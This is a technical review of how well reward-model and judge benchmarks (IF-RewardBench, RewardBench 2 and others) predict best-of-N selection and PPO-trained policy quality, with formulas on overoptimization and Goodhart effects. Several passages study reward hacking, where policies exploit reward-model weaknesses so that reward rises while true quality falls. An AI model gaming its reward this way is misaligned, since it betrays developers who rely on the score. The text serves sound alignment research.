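Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges and reward models in two ways. In the first, the judge gets a checklist of the constraints and decides whether a response meets each one. The response's score is the share of constraints it meets. In the second, general language models compare every pair of responses without a checklist, and reward models score each response directly, also without one.

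Kendall's tau measures how closely the resulting ranking matches the recorded preferences. A tau of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | n/a |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | n/a |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
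| Qwen3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | n/a | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | n/a | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B | n/a | 0.072 |

If no responses had tied scores, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 would mean that it ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people who had not helped to build the benchmark.

The best dedicated reward model, the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 in 2025, scored 0.133. Reward models were tested only without a checklist, so the fair comparison is with Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513 rather than the 0.609 or the human score, and the gap is still very large. Chen and colleagues later raised the best result without a checklist slightly, to 0.524, by giving Qwen3.5-27B written procedures for judging instructions. The model scored 0.411 without those procedures.

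One reason for the low scores is that system prompts and users sometimes give conflicting instructions. About 50 of the instructions come from a benchmark built around such conflicts, and IF-RewardBench's correct rankings give priority to the system prompt. Most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6's tau on these items was −0.568, meaning it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. These conflicts can't fully explain the low scores, because the Skywork model also scored only 0.153 on single messages.

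### Why missed violations are the bottleneck

The judges were much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at noticing when it didn't. The table gives separate F1 scores for the two verdicts.

| Judge | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |
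| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |

The scores for "met" look high partly because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "met" would get an F1 of about 0.85 for that verdict and zero for the other. Qwen3-32B also scored about 0.85 for "met".

Every preference in IF-RewardBench exists because the worse response broke a constraint that the better one met. A judge that overlooks the violation gives both responses the same score, so even a judge that is right about most constraints can rank responses poorly.

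Judges did best on violations of length and format rules and worst on style and situation, where they were also furthest behind people. Ranking responses became harder as prompts included more constraints and when the responses came from stronger models, which make fewer mistakes. A judge that works well early in training may therefore become less useful as the policy improves.

Reasoning and repeated judgments help some judges. GLM-4.6 had a tau of 0.422 when it judged with a checklist. This fell to 0.284 when Wen and colleagues switched off its reasoning, and rose to 0.484 when they took the majority verdict of five attempts. Repeating the judgment made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B.

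### The link to best-of-N results

To test whether the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is, Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions from an online chat service. One of the 16 models wrote eight responses to each instruction, and 15 judges and reward models each chose a favorite. Annotators had marked which constraints every response met, so each judge's score is the average share of constraints that its chosen responses met.

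IF-RewardBench predicted these results better than earlier benchmarks did. Without a checklist, it ranked 96 of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 judges in the same order as the best-of-8 results, compared with 84 for the precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2.

However, the differences in best-of-8 results were small. Responses chosen by GPT-5 mini, the most successful judge, met 85.7% of their constraints, compared with 79.6% for those chosen by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tau without a checklist was zero. With only 300 instructions, the order of judges with similar results is uncertain. The judges also chose among existing responses, so the experiment does not show how a policy trained with each judge would perform.

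## How well reward-model scores predict the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it will select responses in best-of-N sampling better than how well it will train a policy. Training keeps pushing the policy toward responses that earn higher reward, and these may be unlike any in the benchmark. Six studies that trained policies with different reward models disagree about how well a reward model's score predicts the result.

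### Selecting the best of several responses

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of how well reward models select responses. They used the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then scored the responses, and the quality of its highest-scoring response to each prompt determined its best-of-16 score.

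The correlation between reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average best-of-16 scores was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation in best-of-16 scores (0.87² ≈ 0.76). Among the benchmark's domain scores, factuality correlated most strongly with best-of-16 scores overall, and mathematics was an especially good predictor of best-of-16 scores in both mathematics and coding.

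The link was weaker for IFEval, where results also correlated less with those on the other tasks. This lower correlation suggests that recognizing a response that meets IFEval's constraints is partly a separate skill. The RewardBench 2 average is therefore likely to be less useful than the 0.87 figure implies for a developer who mainly wants to select compliant responses.

The result also comes from a fairly weak model. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the reward models had few incorrect ones to reject. With a strong policy, a better reward model may bring only a small gain on these tasks.

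### Training a policy on the scores

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started from the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks. For comparison, Ai2's DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B averaged 60.3. The table shows seven of the runs.

| Reward model's base | Its preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
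| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first reward model is 13 points ahead of the second on RewardBench 2 and 0.9 points ahead in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy trained with it scored 59.8, compared with 60.7 for the policy trained with the second. The difference between the policies may well be chance, so the safest reading is that the two reward models were about equally good for training.

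The benchmark identified bad reward models but could not rank the decent ones. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Policies were worse only when the reward model scored below that range. A reward model that scored 41.4 produced a policy that scored 56.4, one that scored 22.1 left the policy about where it started, and one that scored 6.1 made it far worse.

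A high RewardBench 2 score also did not guarantee a strong policy. The three reward models that Malik and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. Yet the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, and the top-scoring reward model barely improved the policy. Two other reward models had the right base but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, and their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point did not close the gap.

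Malik and colleagues do not establish why the base model matters so much. In a separate test, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, which may help explain this. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might therefore push a Tülu policy toward responses like Llama's, though the experiment did not test this.

RewardBench 2 recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A developer would use the same preference data and settings but start from a model in the policy's own family. The original RewardBench has the same problem. Among the 17 reward models, the one that scored highest on it (89.3) produced a policy that reached only 56.4.

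### Reward models with deliberate errors

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how much quality a policy loses when its reward model is wrong (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*). This is hard to measure with people because nobody can look up their true preference for every new response, so the experiment used a reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model took a turn as the truth, with the other nine as flawed proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

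For each pair, they calculated a normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

*J*\* is the average score that the "true" reward model gives to a policy's responses. π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy after optimization against the proxy reward model, and π\* is the policy after the same optimization against the "true" one. The ratio (*J*\*(π) − *J*\*(π₀)) / (*J*\*(π\*) − *J*\*(π₀)) compares the two gains. For example, if π₀ scores 2.0, π scores 4.1 and π\* scores 5.0, the ratio is 2.1/3.0, or 0.7, so the proxy delivered 70% of the possible gain. A higher ratio is better, and a negative one means the proxy made the policy worse.

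Across the pairs, the rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. When one reward model served as the ground truth, true quality barely fell as N increased, but with another it eventually fell for nearly every proxy.

In best-of-N sampling, reward-model accuracy predicted results best when the benchmark's prompts resembled the ones the policy would face. Accuracy on coding prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with results on coding but 0.24 with results on mathematics. In PPO, matching the subject helped less consistently. Results on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.15 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.31 with accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy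 responds to others. Accuracy also became a steadily weaker predictor of PPO results as they replaced more of the benchmark's prompts with paraphrases.

The predictive value of accuracy also depended on which responses the benchmark compared. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when very good responses were compared with middling ones, while for best-of-N sampling, comparisons between middling and poor responses worked better. The proposed explanation is that PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses, so the reward model's accuracy on good responses matters more.

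Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. Ranking five responses also takes more work than choosing between two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons that annotators had to make, extra responses still helped predict best-of-N results but had no clear benefit for PPO.

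These experiments measure lost quality exactly, but the errors are artificial. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model less reliable without biasing it, whereas real reward models often share biases, such as a preference for long answers. A policy can exploit a consistent bias more easily than random noise. The "true" reward model also had the same base model as the proxies and may have shared some of their errors.

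### Average accuracy and the weakest category

Frick and colleagues used people's votes to judge the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama model first generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that the reward model ranked highest became the better one in a preference pair, and another chosen at random became the worse one. Frick and colleagues then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

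The table compares the resulting ratings with two of the reward models' accuracy scores from Preference Proxy Evaluations.

| Reward model | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on IFEval | Policy's Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 62% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 57% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 64% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 62% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 58% | 1189 |
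| None (starting model) | n/a | n/a | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 54% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 62% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 63% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that rated no higher than the starting model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. The gap between the top and bottom policies is 44 points, so people would prefer the top one in about 56% of direct comparisons.

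The reward models' accuracy on mathematics correlated with the ratings at about 0.75, compared with about 0.16 for their accuracy on IFEval. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on IFEval, so those scores did little to separate better models from worse ones. People voting on responses to their own requests may also care less about exact constraints than about other qualities.

The best predictor of the ratings was how accurately a reward model chose the response that people had preferred in earlier Arena votes. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between this accuracy and the ratings. Among these nine models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to have lower ratings.

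They also compared ways of combining each reward model's scores across six categories of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and instruction following. After putting the categories on a common scale, they tried using scores ranging from a reward model's worst category score to its best. Scores near the low end predicted the ratings better than the average across categories did, with a peak correlation of 0.80.

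Suppose reward model A is 68% accurate in all six categories, while B is 72% accurate in five and 54% in the sixth. B has the higher average (69%), but its preferences in the sixth category are almost random. Frick and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit any such weakness during training. For example, if B scores responses that break a constraint as highly as those that follow it, a policy can get high rewards on prompts with constraints without following them.

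This explanation fits PPO better than their experiment, which used DPO. The policy learned from a fixed set of preference pairs and never received scores for its new responses, so it could not learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A simpler explanation may be that B's pairs for the weak category were nearly random, so the policy learned little from them or learned the wrong things.

Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for harder tests. They tested four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the policies trained with them using PPO. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, coding and safety, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. For mathematics and safety, they used only RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong response. Reward models that scored higher on the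 hard chat comparisons also produced policies whose success with a judge depended less on length and formatting.

The evidence is thin, though. The reported *p*-value of 0.07 is consistent with 12 data points, from four policies on each of three kinds of task. Results for the same policy aren't independent, so the *p*-value understates the uncertainty.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also prefer the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. In one example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. This choice counts as correct in an accuracy test, yet a policy trained with this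 judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

They therefore defined a fidelity score, the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. If *A* is the judge's accuracy and *S* is the share of its correct verdicts that rest on wrong reasons, then

$$\text{fidelity} = A\,(1-S)$$

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked whether a judge's reasons matched them. In a sample of 53 items, its results agreed well with human decisions (F1 score of 0.90).

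On HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, the judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate, at 74.1% and 74.7%. However, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were based on wrong reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. Their fidelity scores, which count only verdicts that were correct for the right reasons, were 44.5% and 30.6%. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved only when Qwen3-14B was the judge. With RRM-32B, the policy's average benchmark score eventually collapsed.

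They repeated the training with five more judges and compared the policies' average scores with the two measures. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity. The results were similar with preference pairs from RewardBench 2 (0.38 and 0.92) and Preference Proxy Evaluations (0.22 and 0.96).

Much of the difference comes from the run that used RRM-32B as the judge. Without it, the published HelpSteer3 scores give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy therefore ranked the other six judges fairly well but did not identify the one that ruined its policy. This failure is serious because developers use benchmarks partly to avoid such runs, but a single run is weak evidence that accuracy is generally uninformative.

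Lai and colleagues also trained their own judges, which allows a more direct comparison. They rewarded one version of each judge for correct verdicts and another only when its reasons were also right. Rewarding correct reasons raised the resulting policies' average score from 57.6 to 59.7 with 8-billion-parameter judges and from 59.4 to 61.7 with 14-billion-parameter judges, while the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by less than one point.

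### Rankings that depend on one model

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two good answers suits a particular user. One answer covers the points the user cares about and the other avoids them, but human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality. The study then used six reward models to select among 16 responses from a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and to train it with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged how well the resulting responses covered each user's points.

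The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these results was only 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, though Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong. Their benchmark did better than two earlier sets of personalized preferences, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, and the reward model that scored highest on it also gave the best results with both methods. But with six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

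InternLM2-1.8B-Reward accounts for most of the disagreement. It came last on the benchmark but second in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Without it, the rank correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

PPO was also much less stable than selection. All six reward models improved the policy's average score when used to select responses, but two lowered it when used to train the policy. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on questions about lifestyle but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on those about society. Ma and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which may have made such failures more likely.

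### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main correlations between benchmark accuracy and later results.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| RewardBench | 10 | Best-of-N | Another reward model's score | 0.75 (rank) |
| RewardBench | 10 | PPO | Another reward model's score | 0.61 (rank) |
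| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| RM-Bench | 4 | PPO | Mathematics, coding and safety | 0.55 |
| HelpSteer3 | 7 | PPO | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best-of-16 | Judged fit to the user | 0.26 (rank) |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | PPO | Judged fit to the user | 0.37 (rank) |

The correlation depends heavily on the range of reward models tested. Malik and colleagues' PPO runs gave a correlation of 0.72 across 17 reward models, but they had made three of those bad on purpose, and the correlation across the other 14 is −0.72. Almost any benchmark can separate a reward model with flipped labels from a good one. Frick and colleagues instead chose strong reward models because these would be the hardest to tell apart, and found that the original RewardBench ranked them the wrong way round.

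How well the reward model matches the policy explains most of that negative correlation. Among the nine decent reward models that shared the policy's base model and prompts, the correlation is only −0.26, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues built every reward model from the same model as the policy, so mismatch could not affect their results. Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen policy, and none of their six reward models came from the Qwen family.

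Studies also differ in how far they let the policy move. A common measure of this distance is the average of the log ratio in PPO's penalty. For best-of-N sampling, it comes to

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

or about 1.8 when N is 16. PPO has no fixed limit, particularly when developers set the penalty to zero, as both Wen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did. The further a policy moves, the less its responses resemble those in the benchmark. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found a stronger link for selection, though Ma and colleagues' small sample showed the reverse.

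Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.22 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.77 across nine policies, and about −0.53 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.37 across seven. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, and the best of many will usually look somewhat better than it is.

The choice of outcome measure matters most for instruction following. Lai and colleagues' average covers eight benchmarks, including IFBench and Arena-Hard-v2, in which a judge model scores responses to general requests. The table shows the results for six of their policies.

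| Judge used in training | Average | Arena-Hard-v2 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.9 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 46.6 | 35.0 |
| 8B judge trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 53.1 | 30.3 |
| 8B judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 59.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 51.0 | 29.6 |
| 14B judge trained on verdicts | 59.4 | 55.9 | 31.6 |
| 14B judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 61.7 | 60.2 | 31.6 |

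Training with each of the six judges raised the policy's average score, but five of the six policies scored lower on IFBench than the starting model. Most of these drops are small enough to be due to chance. Across the six policies, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.90 with the average score but at −0.36 with IFBench. With so few policies, the negative correlation isn't evidence that higher fidelity harms compliance, but it doesn't support using fidelity to predict compliance either. Malik and colleagues' PPO scores are also averages, so they can't show whether a reward model that scores well on precise instructions trains a policy that follows them.

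## Why reward-model accuracy and policy performance come apart

Ranking accuracy depends only on which response a reward model scores higher. What a policy learns from the scores also depends on how large the errors are, how far apart the scores are, which responses the policy generates, and how the training algorithm handles each error. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in all of these.

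### Selecting for errors

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring of many responses will usually be better than average, but its score will also tend to overstate its quality. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

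Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of a high score is real. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero, a response with score *c* has an expected quality of

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=c] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,c$$

where σ_q² is the variance of quality and σ_e² is the variance of the error. When the two variances are equal, half of the score is real. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the winner in best-of-16 sampling has an average score of about 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25. A perfect reward model would have picked a response with a quality of about 1.77.

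Wen and colleagues used the same assumptions to connect this share to accuracy. A reward model ranks two responses wrongly when the difference between its errors outweighs the difference in quality, so accuracy also depends on the ratio of the two variances. They solved their equations numerically, but the relationship has a simple form. If *A* is the accuracy on pairs, the share of a high score that is real is

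$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

About 10% of a rise in score would be real if the reward model's accuracy were 60%, 50% if it were 75%, and 90% if it were 90%. At the 54% to 64% accuracy that Frick and colleagues measured on IFEval pairs, the real share would be only 2% to 18%. These figures are rough because compliance isn't normally distributed, but they show that when a policy optimizes for a score only slightly better than chance, little of the rise is real.

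Wen and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to compare their own reward models with the predicted curve, and some were far from it. Errors don't always behave like this, so accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much of a gain is real.

### Why quality can fall

The normal-distribution case also can't explain why quality sometimes gets worse with more selection, because in that case choosing from more responses always raises the winner's average quality. In the example, going from 16 responses to 1,000 raises it from 1.25 to 2.29, even though half of the winner's score is still error.

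Gao and colleagues observed something different. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. As they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the true reward rose and then fell. They fitted one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

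Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-N sampling gives the highest true reward at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses per prompt, and drawing more lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

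Larger reward models generally gave better results. Adding a KL penalty did not increase the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning results also fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model.

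Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors were not normally distributed or another effect was at work. That effect could be extremal Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* explains as optimization pushing past the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimizing too hard can be useless or harmful, depending on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

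Now suppose that one response in 1,000 in this example triggers a glitch and gets a score of 10 regardless of its quality. Best-of-16 sampling includes such a response only 1.6% of the time, so the average quality of the winner barely drops, from 1.25 to 1.23. Best-of-1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.84. With 10,000 responses, a glitched response nearly always wins and the gain disappears. If the glitch occurred mainly in bad responses, quality would end up below where it started.

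This would barely affect the score on an accuracy test, because only about one random pair in 500 contains such a response. A benchmark can therefore give nearly the same score to a reward model that is safe to optimize against and one that isn't.

How far optimization can usefully go also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

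$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, *K* is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *pM* is 5,000, the logarithm is about 9.2, and letting the policy move further than that cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 12%.

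They tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preferences. Curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. But the ceiling levels off and never declines, so it describes how much a developer can gain, not how much damage further training might do.

### Correct rankings with nearly equal scores

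Suppose one reward model gives four responses to the tiramisu prompt, ordered from best to worst, scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and a second gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first ranks all six pairs correctly (100% accuracy), while the second gets one wrong (83%). But the second model's scores have more than 700 times the variance, and a policy trained on them may improve faster.

The reason is that policy-gradient methods such as PPO train on advantages, which are tiny when all the likely responses score about the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

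$$\left(\text{reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times larger. The variance covers only responses that the policy is likely to write, so the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. This is another reason, besides the base-model mismatch in Malik and colleagues' experiments, why the best reward model may depend on the policy.

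In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth. They built five reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of these six models and ArmoRM itself.

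| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models even raised true reward more than ArmoRM itself, which defined the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and negatively with accuracy alone.

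That negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because Razin and colleagues built the squeezed one to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve a policy. High variance also doesn't help without accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in true reward. The advantage of an imperfect reward model was also temporary, since with longer training true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

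The algorithm also matters. These experiments mainly used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn scores of 0.53 and 0.50 into advantages as large as those from well-separated scores. That would remove most of the difference in the tiramisu example, but it would also magnify any random error in nearly equal scores.

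Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 is enough to select the best recipe. This helps explain why reward-model accuracy has usually predicted the results of best-of-N sampling better than the results of training.

### Responses that the benchmark does not contain

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's pairs contrast a good recipe with an obviously bad one, and a reward model gets 95% of these right. The other 20% contrast two recipes like those the policy writes, and the model gets 55% of these right. Its benchmark accuracy is 87%, but policy training will involve only the second kind of pair, on which it does little better than chance.

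The table above has an example of this. The reward model trained on other models' responses is 13 points more accurate on such responses than the one trained on the policy's own, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Wen and colleagues found that building the benchmark from the policy's own responses did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of policy performance. It lowered accuracy's rank correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised its correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65.

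The two findings may be compatible. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which probably harms accuracy on every kind of response, whereas Razin and colleagues varied the kinds of response in the training data. A policy's responses also change as it trains, so those collected at the start won't include the strings of bold keywords that Pyatkin and colleagues' model ended up writing.

If accuracy is a weak predictor of policy performance partly because the policy moves during training, it should predict better when the policy stays close to its starting point. Wen and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with different penalties on KL divergence, and the rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one. However, the most accurate reward model tended to produce a lower-ranked policy than it did without the penalty, so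 the penalty did not make accuracy a better way to choose the best one.

### Errors that help

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that some errors are harmless and others speed up learning.

Their proofs concern a simplified policy that answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list of responses. Each response *y* has a vector of features, φ(*y*), and the policy's parameters θ determine its probability:

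$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle}}{\sum_z e^{\langle\phi(z),\theta\rangle}}$$

The exponent ⟨φ(*y*), θ⟩ is called the logit, and raising it makes the response more likely relative to the others. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The main theorem also assumes that the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that reinforcing one response does not directly change another's logit. Each logit then changes at the rate

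$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the response's reward and *V* is the policy's average reward. A response gains ground quickly if it is good, but also if it is merely above average and already likely.

In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%, and a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 50%. Three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The average reward is zero, so the best response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best response becomes less likely at first. The policy soon gives the mediocre response nearly all the time, which leaves few chances to reinforce anything else, so learning stalls.

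Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1. The average reward drops to −0.9. The best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while every other logit shrinks. The policy moves straight to the best response, even though the reward model is less accurate.

Low reward variance does not explain the stall, because the true rewards in this example start with a variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the wrong ones. The variance collapses only once the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time.

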